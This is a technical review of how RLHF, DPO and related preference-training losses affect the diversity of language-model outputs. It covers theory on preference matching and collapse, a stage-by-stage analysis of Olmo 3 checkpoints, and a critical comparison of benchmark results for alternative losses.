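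3. Replace the reward of every good response $y$ with $r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, and leave the other rewards alone.
4. Continue with the usual reinforcement learning update.

The added term exactly cancels the higher probability that the reference model gives the anchor, so all responses above the reward threshold are equally likely under the new target. In the three-response example, with a threshold of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, B and C each get 50%, whereas the ordinary target gives C almost all the probability. The drawback is that MARA ignores differences in reward above the threshold, so C's higher reward no longer makes it more likely than B.

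In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to produce both about equally often. The results on open-ended text are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chat prompts with a learned reward. They used a separate reward model to score its answers to creative questions, and counted how many functionally different answers it gave.

| | Separate reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Different answers |
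|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA improved the reward and the variety of wording, but the variety of meaning stayed at or slightly below GRPO's level. The counts of different answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so even the gain from 4.0 to 4.6 is uncertain.

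A plausible reason for this pattern is that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, and one idea can have thousands of wordings. Its bonus is also larger for texts that are unlikely under the reference model, which are often longer in open-ended writing. At $\beta=0.1$, a response whose log-probability is 50 below the anchor's gets a bonus of 5 units of reward.

In drug design, where the individual outcome matters, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than an established method across four settings. Broader measures of how much the molecules differed in structure did not improve consistently.

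### When judges disagree

The arguments so far treat reward as a measure of quality. But in preference data a difference in reward often records a split between people. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ask what happens to that split when the reward model captures it perfectly. They call a policy preference matching if

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(r(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(r(x,y'))}.$$

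Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 80% of judges prefer one response to another, a policy that matches their preferences writes the first four times as often as the second. RLHF's target policy also depends on the reference model and $\beta$, so it generally matches the judges only if $\beta=1$ and the reference model assigns all responses equal probability. Otherwise the proportions are distorted. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the policy almost never writes the response the minority prefers.

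Xiao and colleagues mainly argue that preference collapse can happen even with a KL penalty, because the policy inherits any extreme imbalance in the reference model. They add that other f-divergences are worse in one respect, since their targets are not proportional to $\exp(r)$ even when $\beta=1$ and the reference model is uniform. Raheja and Pochhi instead cite this work for the claim that collapse comes from having no KL penalty, and it does show that maximising reward alone leaves only the top response.

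To find a penalty that does match preferences, Xiao and colleagues add an unknown function $R(\pi)$ of a response's probability to its reward, and maximise

$$\sum_i\pi_i\big(r_i+R(\pi_i)\big)$$

for probabilities that sum to one. At the optimum, $r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)$ must be the same for every response. In a matching policy $r_i$ equals $\log\pi_i$ plus a constant, so the other two terms must equal $-\log\pi_i$ plus a constant. Those two terms are the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ gives

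$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

Both constants add a fixed amount to the total, so they don't affect the optimum. The remaining term, averaged over the policy, is the policy's entropy. The matching objective is therefore reward plus entropy, with an entropy coefficient of exactly 1 and no reference model.

### Why plain matching produces gibberish

A 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model trained this way wrote unreadable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the number of possible responses, nearly all of which are meaningless. If only one string in $10^{50}$ made sense, sensible text would need a reward about 115 units higher than gibberish to get half the probability.

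Their practical version uses the entropy term only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and the ordinary KL term elsewhere. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. A whole response of a hundred tokens almost never has a probability that high, so these thresholds make sense only if training applies them to each token. In that case, the theorem about whole responses doesn't directly apply.

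Xiao and colleagues tested the method by sampling two responses to a prompt, computing how the policy divides its probability between them, and measuring the KL divergence from the division that the reward model implies. For Llama 2 7B, the divergence fell from 2.23 with ordinary RLHF to 1.57 with matching at a threshold of 0.3. Entropy also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, and ordinary RLHF had the highest entropy at every $\beta$ they tried. These entropies are too small to describe whole responses, so they are presumably averages per token. Since matching also raised the average length from 108 to 254 tokens, the entropy of the whole response may still have risen. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would see more variety.

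### Controlling variety separately

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep the reference model but give variety its own setting. The KL penalty does two jobs, which become visible when one splits it:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

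The entropy term $H(\pi)$ rewards variety, and the other term rewards text that the reference model finds likely. Soft preference learning (SPL), their method, replaces the first $\beta$ with a separate coefficient $\alpha$. The target becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big).$$

SPL also has a pairwise loss. It is DPO's loss with $\alpha$ multiplying the policy's log-probabilities and $\beta$ multiplying the reference model's.

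The next table shows the target's probability of response A when 80% of judges prefer A to B and these are the only possible responses.

| | Reference model even | Reference model writes B 1,000 times as often |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO, β = 1 | 80% | 0.4% |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |
| SPL, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 99.9% | 97% |
| SPL, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 80% | 67% |
| Plain matching (α = 1, β = 0) | 80% | 80% |

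With two coefficients, a developer can avoid DPO's choice between following the reference model's habits and overruling the minority. Splitting the penalty also reconciles Slocum and colleagues' claim that the KL penalty causes the loss of variety with Sinha and colleagues' claim that the penalty counteracts this loss. The penalty favours variety, but developers usually make it weak so that the reward can change the model, which also weakens its entropy term.

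The SPL target is DPO's target with every probability raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled. This resembles sampling at a higher temperature, a common way to make a model's output more random, except that it acts on whole responses. Ordinary temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely at every step, so a long answer almost always contains some nonsense. Raising whole-response probabilities to a power keeps the responses in the same order of likelihood.

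Slocum and colleagues compared SPL with DPO at a higher temperature on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity in all nine combinations of measures. It also beat other common sampling methods in six.

Plain DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest grade-school problems, SPL solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a higher temperature. Variety helps when a model can try many times and someone can recognise a correct answer, but for a single attempt it is usually better to concentrate on the most promising approach.

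### Should a policy reproduce people's opinions?

Xiao and colleagues want models to match the distribution of human preferences only on questions without a single correct answer. If 20% of judges pick a false statement, there is no reason for a model to repeat it 20% of the time.

Disagreement can also be noise. Raters disagree on 37% of the pairs in the HH-RLHF dialogue data, and Slocum and colleagues cite evidence that much of this is random error. Favouring the majority then helps average out these errors, which may be why SPL performed best with $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1. Other disagreements are too trivial for the model to need to favour either side. If 52% of people prefer one of two synonyms, DPO's target at $\beta=0.01$ uses the preferred word about 3,000 times as often as the other.

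Even when people really disagree, a policy that matches the probabilities of responses can misrepresent how common each opinion is. Suppose 60% of people hold one view and 40% hold another, and the model can express the first view in two equivalent ways but the second in only one. Each wording of the majority view beats the minority view 60% of the time, so its Bradley-Terry strength is 1.5 against 1. A policy that matches these strengths writes the three responses 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the time, so the minority view appears in 25% of responses although 40% of people hold it. With ten wordings of the majority view, the minority view's share falls to 6%.

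The reference model can correct for this. If it gives the two views equal probability, with the majority's half split between its two wordings, RLHF's target at $\beta=1$ gives the minority exactly 40%. Xiao and colleagues treat the reference model as a source of bias, but it also stops the number of wordings from determining the result. A policy thus reproduces shares of opinion when the rewards reflect those shares, the coefficient on entropy is 1, and something corrects for the number of ways to express each view.

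Reproducing the share of people who prefer each answer may still be the wrong goal, because a user who asks once gets only one opinion, picked at random. For many contested questions, a response that sets out the main views would serve that user better.

### Popular answers and useful answers

It is also hard to tell from judges' choices how much an answer matters to them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much utility can be lost as a result. In their model, each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$, where $s$ sets how reliably choices follow utility. (They call it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average utility the method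 achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data.

Suppose a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from any other response, while everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. With $s=5$, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other response is 0.08. However strong a user's preference is, it counts for at most one win per comparison, so single comparisons can't show which response has the higher average utility. A matching policy would treat A the same as the others.

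From examples like this one, Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $s=5$ and 5 at $s=10$. Training towards a Nash equilibrium achieves this limit. The resulting policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the best allowed policy, and that restricts how much lower its average utility can be.

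RLHF and DPO have no such protection once a KL limit keeps them near the reference model. Their distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. To see how, take $s=10$ and three responses:

| | Utility for most users | Utility for 1 user in 5,000 | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.022% |
| Response B | 0 | 1 | 0.025% |
| Response C | 1 | 0 | – |

If C appears in nearly all comparisons, B gets a higher learned reward than A because B beats C slightly more often than A does. If the reference model also almost never writes C, the KL limit restricts the choice to A and B, and training selects B, whose average utility is 500 times lower than A's.

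This case requires comparisons dominated by a response that the policy can hardly ever write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference model itself. Their result also concerns average benefit, which a policy with no variety could maximise. The result matters here because it undermines a common defence of collapse, that the surviving answer at least serves people best overall.

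### Training again on the model's own comparisons

Many developers repeat preference training, collecting new comparisons of the current model's responses each time. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses what happens over many rounds of IPO. In each round the new reference model is a blend of the current policy, with weight $\kappa$, and a fixed original model. A share $\lambda$ of the compared responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. With $\mu_t$ for that mixture, the next policy is

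$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{\kappa}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\kappa}\exp\!\big(p(y\text{ beats }\mu_t)/\beta\big).$$

If the current policy always becomes the next reference model ($\kappa=1$), each round increases the policy's preference for the winning response, on top of the increases from all earlier rounds. The table shows how often the policy writes A when there are two possible responses, A and B, the starting model writes each equally often, and 70% of judges prefer A.

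| | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 55% | 65% | 88% | 99.995% |
| β = 0.1 | 88% | 99.8% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A stronger penalty only delays the collapse, because it limits the distance from the previous policy rather than from the original model. The paper proves that whenever preferences follow a consistent ranking, and are stronger between answers further apart in that ranking, as under Bradley-Terry, entropy eventually falls every round and approaches zero.

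Keeping some weight on the original model limits this. In the two-response case, the final log-odds equal the log-odds after a single round multiplied by $1/(1-\kappa)$. With $\beta=1$ and $\kappa=0.9$, the policy ends up giving the more likely response a probability of 88%, the same as after one round of training with $\beta=0.1$.

Cyclic preferences lead to instability instead. Suppose three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+c$. Writing each answer a third of the time is a fixed point of the process, but the policy moves away from it and keeps circling if

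$$\kappa^2+\frac{c^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1.$$

With 70/30 splits, $\beta=0.1$ and all comparisons drawn from the current policy, the model would favour one answer after one round and a different one a few rounds later, even if the reference model never changes. Taking half of the compared responses from a fixed source would be enough to make the even split stable.

The paper tests these predictions by computing the updates for 5,042 four-response preference tables built from human ratings. Heavier reliance on the current policy and a smaller $\beta$ drove entropy towards zero in the tables with consistent rankings and made the swings larger in those with cycles. The paper also derives similar behaviour for DPO. The simulations did not use a language model, so they leave out shared parameters and early stopping, either of which could speed up or slow down the collapse in a real system.

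## At which stage of training is diversity lost in practice?

Many models are trained with supervised fine-tuning, then a preference loss, then reinforcement learning, and any of these stages can make their answers less varied. To find out which ones do, researchers save a copy of the model after each stage and compare how varied the copies' responses are.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared diversity after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarised Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning, and even summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. On instruction following they found no meaningful difference,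 perhaps because their measures suit short texts. A stronger KL penalty reduced variety further. That can't hold at every strength, since a strong enough penalty would leave the more varied fine-tuned model unchanged.

Their comparison starts from the fine-tuned model, so it leaves out any variety that supervised fine-tuning already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured each step and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs differently.

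### Olmo 3, stage by stage

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues tracked diversity through the whole training pipeline of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint from every stage. They studied 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters and all descended from one base model.

The Think models reason at length before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by just two teacher models. This was followed by DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks. The Instruct models, which answer directly, went through the same three stages, but their supervised data came from more sources and their 260,000 preference pairs included longer conversations. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

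Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries and code to stories and contested questions, and removed the reasoning before scoring. They measured diversity with the length-corrected word measure, the embedding distance, the Vendi score, and a measure that uses a classifier to judge whether two responses imply or contradict each other. The table shows changes in embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's level, averaged over the tasks.

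| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct row omits a step, because supervised fine-tuning in that line started from the Think model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. Variety fell to 38% of the base level after the first round of supervised fine-tuning, rose to 62% after the second, which used broader data, and fell to 39% after DPO. DPO removed about a tenth of the variety left before it in the Think line and more than a third in the Instruct line.

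The averages also combine very different results across tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO lowered diversity by 63 points on predicting the output of a program and 53 on summarising news articles, but only 2 on WildBench, a set of real user requests. It raised diversity by 21 points on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K).

The RL-Zero models also improved less, which makes their 93% less impressive. Their first answers on GSM8K were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Their stories beat the base model's in only about half of comparisons. Their rewards also came mostly from checks on mathematics, code and formatting, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning on human preferences, which Kirk and colleagues tested.

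The diversity measures sometimes conflict. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, the embedding distance between answers was 78% lower for the final Think model than for the base model. But the classifier found slightly more contradiction than agreement among the Think model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the model was expressing different views or just being inconsistent.

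They also tested whether reasoning before answering made the Think models' answers alike. They suppressed the reasoning, saw accuracy drop, and concluded that variety did not recover on any task. Their scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. Without reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled on Reddit posts, from 0.16 to 0.32, and more than doubled on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the added variety probably came from bad ones.

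### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer?

A model can lose variety just by making fewer mistakes, because there are many ways to be wrong. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore computed the embedding distance both among all 16 responses and among only the correct ones. If the distance falls among all responses but not among correct ones, the model has lost variety only in its errors. If both distances fall equally, its correct answers have also become less varied.

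The next table applies this to the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall among correct responses by the fall among all responses.

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
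| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| Longer programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues report lower shares for most tasks: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and 38% for MBPP. It is unclear how they got the MBPP figure, since the share calculated from the final Think model's scores is also about 65%. On HumanEval, at least, nearly all the lost variety was in incorrect programs.

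The method needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, so the base model's figure comes mainly from problems that are easy for it. Easy problems often have one obvious solution, which would make the base model's correct answers look less varied than they would on the full set. The true narrowing may therefore be greater than the table shows.

The same scores can isolate the effect of the DPO stage. In the Instruct line, DPO reduced the distance among correct answers from 0.110 to 0.067 on algebra and from 0.140 to 0.082 on geometry. Accuracy also fell, from 56% to 51% on algebra and from 26% to 23% on geometry. This is the study's clearest evidence that useful variety was lost at the DPO stage.

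Summaries have no list of correct answers, so one has to weigh the loss of variety against a judge's scores. On the news articles, DPO cut the Instruct model's embedding distance by two thirds but raised its win rate against the reference summaries from 20% to 95%. Most users would accept that trade. On Reddit posts, the distance fell by a quarter and the win rate fell from 72% to 70%.

Variety among correct answers is useful when a model answers a question many times and takes the most common answer. Two of the models had almost the same accuracy on algebra, about 49%, but one model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 points for the more varied model and 7 for the other.

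### Why DPO sometimes added variety

DPO increased the embedding distance on GSM8K in the Instruct line, and very slightly on algebra, geometry and MBPP in the Think line. The GSM8K gain was not a matter of extra mistakes. The distance among correct answers rose from 0.098 to 0.137, and accuracy rose too. (Reinforcement learning then removed more than DPO had added.)

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can partly correct a model that supervised fine-tuning has made too narrow. This fits how the loss works, because DPO changes the odds between responses and does not always favour the common one. If a model solves a problem one way 90% of the time and another way 10% of the time, preference pairs that multiply the odds of the rarer method by nine make the two equally common. Pairs that multiply the odds of the common method by nine raise its share to about 99%. The effect on variety therefore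 depends on whether the chosen responses resemble what the model already tends to write.

Their explanation of why DPO did so little in the Think line is less convincing. They say that a model that has already collapsed gets small updates because DPO's gradient is proportional to the gap in implicit reward between the two responses. In fact, a pair's weight shrinks as that gap grows. The updates could still be small if the chosen and rejected responses were very similar, but that depends on the pairs, which differ between the two lines.

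This uncertainty affects the whole study, because each stage changes both the data and the method, and a later stage can't remove diversity that is already gone. The study covers one family of models at one size, so its figures show where diversity was lost in these particular pipelines, not how DPO affects diversity in general.

### Too uniform or too varied

A base model's answers may also vary more than people's do, in which case losing some variety is an improvement. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, check whether a model is as varied as the people it is meant to imitate by comparing its distribution of answers with the human distribution for the same prompt.

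The measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers are the same. If people split evenly between two options, their collision probability is 0.5. If a model splits 80/20, its collision probability is 0.68. The collision ratio is the model's probability divided by people's, here 0.68/0.5, or 1.36. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. For long answers, which almost never match exactly, a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces the exact match.

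They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On three opinion surveys, three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth was close to the human level of 1. On programming problems, the two Gemma models were too uniform and the two Qwen models too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers then moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. On the surveys, every model was within 10% of the human level after about 3,000 examples. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level, and the one that had started near 1 reached 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

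Errors in fitting can push the ratio either way. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and repeated training runs give 60/40 half the time and 40/60 the other half. The runs are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.52, compared with 0.5 for people, so random error makes each model's answers less varied than people's. A model's answers are too varied if it starts with nearly equal probabilities and has not yet learned that people strongly favour one answer.

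Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the mismatch. With $p$ for the human distribution, $q$ for the model's and $C$ for the collision probability,

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The proof compares distributions over pairs of answers, because a collision involves two answers. The KL divergence between these distributions is twice $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. The gap in collision probability can't exceed their total variation distance, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most the square root of half their KL divergence, or $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$.

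This is forward KL, which supervised fine-tuning on human answers reduces. After training on all the survey data, its median was between 0.012 and 0.045, depending on the model and survey. A divergence of that size limits the gap to at most 0.11 to 0.21, and the median gaps were only 0.02 to 0.03. The bound is of little use for long text because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, 200 tokens give a total of 2, which puts the bound at 1.4, above the largest possible gap of 1.

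Supervised fine-tuning, then, moves a model's diversity towards that of its training data and does not inherently reduce it. This helps explain the large drop in the Think line, where two teachers wrote all the examples.

Preference training is different because its target policy is not the human distribution of answers. Better training can narrow the gap between the policy and its target, but any gap between the target and the human distribution remains, however much data there is. Skobelev and colleagues did not measure either gap in a preference-trained model.

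### Do annotators prefer familiar text?

Annotators' preferences might make the target policy narrow. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and that this "typicality bias" is a major cause of mode collapse. In the preference data they examined, annotators tended to choose the response to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the responses were matched for correctness.

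The formula for RLHF's target policy shows what such a bias would do. Suppose the learned reward is the true quality $u$ plus a small bonus for familiarity, $\eta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The target becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\eta/\beta}\exp\!\big(u(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If one of two equally good responses is three times as likely as the other under the reference model, the odds without the bonus stay at 3 to 1 for every $\beta$. With $\eta=0.1$, they are 3.3 to 1 at $\beta=1$, 9 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$ and about 177,000 to 1 at $\beta=0.01$. The bias comes from the data and the objective amplifies it, so both contribute to the loss of diversity.

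To restore diversity, Zhang and colleagues propose prompting the model for several responses, each with a probability, instead of a single answer. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring*, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. But the gain may not come from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with just asking for many answers, on questions with many valid ones. In up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 94% of the valid ones when asked for probabilities and 92% when not, while GPT-4o covered 87% with probabilities and 93% without.

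The prompt's success shows that a model can still list varied answers on request. This is weak evidence about the cause, since it could be true whether the annotators or the loss had narrowed the model's first choice. The prompt's success also counts against Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the problem can't be fixed at inference time alone, since the only such fix they tried was suppressing the reasoning.

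### Separating the loss from the data

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, controlled the data much more tightly. They trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural contrast such as individualism versus collectivism. The training data always favoured the same side. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all made that side dominant in the models' answers, including on topics absent from training.

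That was expected with data this one-sided. Less obviously, the models also got worse at arguing for the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. More training and a weaker KL penalty both made this worse, so asking for variety may stop working if training goes far enough. The experiment does not rank the three methods, because Dierking and colleagues had no common scale for how strongly each one affected the model, and only one model received both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

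The proposed remedy is a form of distribution matching. The developer sets a target for how often each view should appear, and training maximises reward while keeping the policy's mix of views close to that target. In theory, this changes how often each view appears without changing the relative probabilities RLHF would give to responses that express the same view.

The loss has some effect of its own, since Kim and colleagues got different entropies from five losses trained on the same pairs. Measuring how much it reduces diversity in a real pipeline would take experiments that change one thing at a time. An easy first experiment would be to train each Olmo 3 line's fine-tuned checkpoint on the other line's preference pairs. If DPO still removes little diversity from the Think model, the earlier narrowing explains the difference between the lines. If the large drop instead occurs in the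 model trained on the Instruct pairs, the pairs explain it.

Supervised training on only the chosen responses would be a useful control. If it reduced diversity as much as DPO does, the chosen text would be enough to explain the reduction. To test for annotator bias, one could select pairs so that the chosen responses are, on average, no more likely under the reference model than the rejected ones, and train again with the same loss function. All these runs would need to be compared at similar quality and a similar distance from the reference model, because a method can look diverse just because it changed the model less.

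## Which losses do best when tested side by side?

Papers that propose a preference loss usually report that it beats DPO. Their results are hard to combine because DPO's score changes with the starting model, the preference data, the judge and the amount of tuning. The most useful tests train the same starting model on the same pairs with each of several losses.

### Thirteen losses, one starting model

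Kim and colleagues ran such a test with Pythia-2.8B on the HH-RLHF dialogue data. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, then trained a copy with each loss for one epoch, using $\beta=0.1$ and the same learning rate and batch size for every copy. For 100 test prompts, GPT-4 compared each copy's answers with the dataset's preferred responses and with the starting model's answers. It judged every pair twice, once in each order.

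The f-DPO losses differ from one another in how they penalize diverging from the reference model. The pairwise f-PO losses differ in how they compare the predicted winner with the label, and the Bregman losses differ in how they compare the predicted odds of a preference with the true odds.

| Loss | Wins against preferred responses | Wins against starting model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5% | – | 3.508 |
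| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.801 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.354 |
| f-DPO, alpha-divergence | 47.5% | 64.0% | 3.125 |
| f-DPO, Jensen-Shannon | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.723 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 53.5% | 72.0% | 2.369 |
| f-PO, reverse KL (EXO) | 49.5% | 70.5% | 2.321 |
| f-PO, Jeffrey | 51.5% | 68.0% | 2.436 |
| f-PO, alpha-divergence | 52.0% | 75.5% | 2.298 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | 54.5% | 76.0% | 2.531 |
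| Bregman, KLIEP | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.901 |
| Bregman, LSIF | 50.5% | 72.5% | 2.908 |
| Bregman, Basu | 51.0% | 75.5% | 2.803 |
| Bregman, scaled Basu (SBA) | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.010 |

Among the f-DPO versions, a higher win rate against the preferred responses always came with lower entropy. All four f-PO versions had higher win rates than DPO but lower entropy. The Bregman losses, however, at least matched DPO on both win rate and entropy, and SBA had the highest win rate of all. Both the Bregman losses and SBA are Kim and colleagues' own proposals.

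Forward KL's high entropy is less impressive because the model barely differed from the starting model (first row) in either entropy or wins against the preferred responses. The same $\beta$ sets penalties of different strengths under different divergences, so using one value for all the f-DPO losses does not compare them fairly.

The trade-off between entropy and win rate also differed on another task. Kim and colleagues used the best version of each family to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. Jensen-Shannon f-PO now had both higher entropy than DPO (0.302 against 0.276) and a higher win rate (52.5% against 47.0%). Chi-squared f-DPO was lower than DPO on both measures, at 0.258 and 46.0%. SBA was again highest on both, at 0.318 and 61.0%.

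### How secure is SBA's lead?

The win rates in the dialogue test are imprecise because it used only 100 prompts. If all 200 judgements, two per prompt, were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. If GPT-4 always gave the same verdict in both orders, the margin would be about 10 points. The margin on the difference between two losses is larger still, though using the same prompts for both should narrow it somewhat. SBA's lead of 8.5 points over DPO could therefore be chance. Forward KL's deficit of 14 points is harder to attribute to chance.

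SBA also had more chances to do well, because Kim and colleagues tried eight values of its extra setting, $\lambda$, and used the best one in the main comparison. This setting controls how the loss weights pairs with different margins. The unscaled Basu loss differs from SBA only by a constant factor of $4(1+\lambda)$.

| λ | SBA | Unscaled Basu |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 48.0% | 49.0% |
| 0 | 53.5% | 48.5% |
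| 0.5 | 52.5% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 56.5% | 50.5% |
| 1.2 | 57.0% | failed |
| 1.5 | 53.5% | failed |
| 2 | 47.0% | failed |
| 3 | 46.0% | failed |

SBA's win rate averages about 52% over the eight values of $\lambda$. If all eight models had that true win rate and the errors were independent, we would expect the best one to score 57% to 59% on a test this small. However, the scores rise and fall fairly smoothly around $\lambda=1.2$, which hints at a real effect.

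At $\lambda=1$, the unscaled loss is LSIF, and SBA is LSIF divided by eight. The two scored 50.5% and 56.5%. Dividing a loss by a constant is much like lowering the learning rate, and RMSprop, the optimiser in this test, should largely cancel the effect. The two losses have the same divergence and the same solution, so the six-point gap came from either the size of the training steps or chance. Most gaps between different divergences in the main table are no larger than this.

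For the summarisation test, Kim and colleagues set $\lambda$ to −0.5, a value at which SBA had scored slightly below DPO on dialogue. SBA's 14-point lead over DPO on summaries is encouraging, but no single setting of SBA has beaten DPO on both tasks.

### What happened to f-PO's lead

Han and colleagues had earlier reported a much larger lead for f-PO on the same kind of dialogue, also using Pythia-2.8B with GPT-4 as judge. Both tests used the alpha-divergence version of f-PO with $\alpha=0.1$. The table compares win rates against the preferred responses.

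| Loss | Original f-PO test | Later test by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.0% | 48.5% |
| EXO | 51.0% | 49.5% |
| f-PO, alpha-divergence | 56.0% | 52.0% |

The lead over DPO shrank from 19 points to 3.5, mainly because DPO did better. Han and colleagues had copied the DPO and EXO scores from the paper by Ji and colleagues that introduced EXO, so only the researchers proposing a rival method had tuned DPO. The f-PO test also used only the helpful part of the dialogue data and set $\beta$ to 0.5, so differences in set-up may explain part of the change. The three losses ranked in the same order in both tests, but the gaps in the later test are well within the noise.

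In the original f-PO test, better data also raised win rates. In a second round, a reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and each loss was used to train on those scores. DPO's win rate rose from 37.0% to 49.0%, EXO's from 51.0% to 60.0% and f-PO's from 56.0% to 63.5%. A much simpler method, with no preference training of the policy, did about as well as f-PO. It sampled 128 answers from the starting model and kept the one with the highest reward, which won 63.0% of the time. This method needs far more compute to answer each question.

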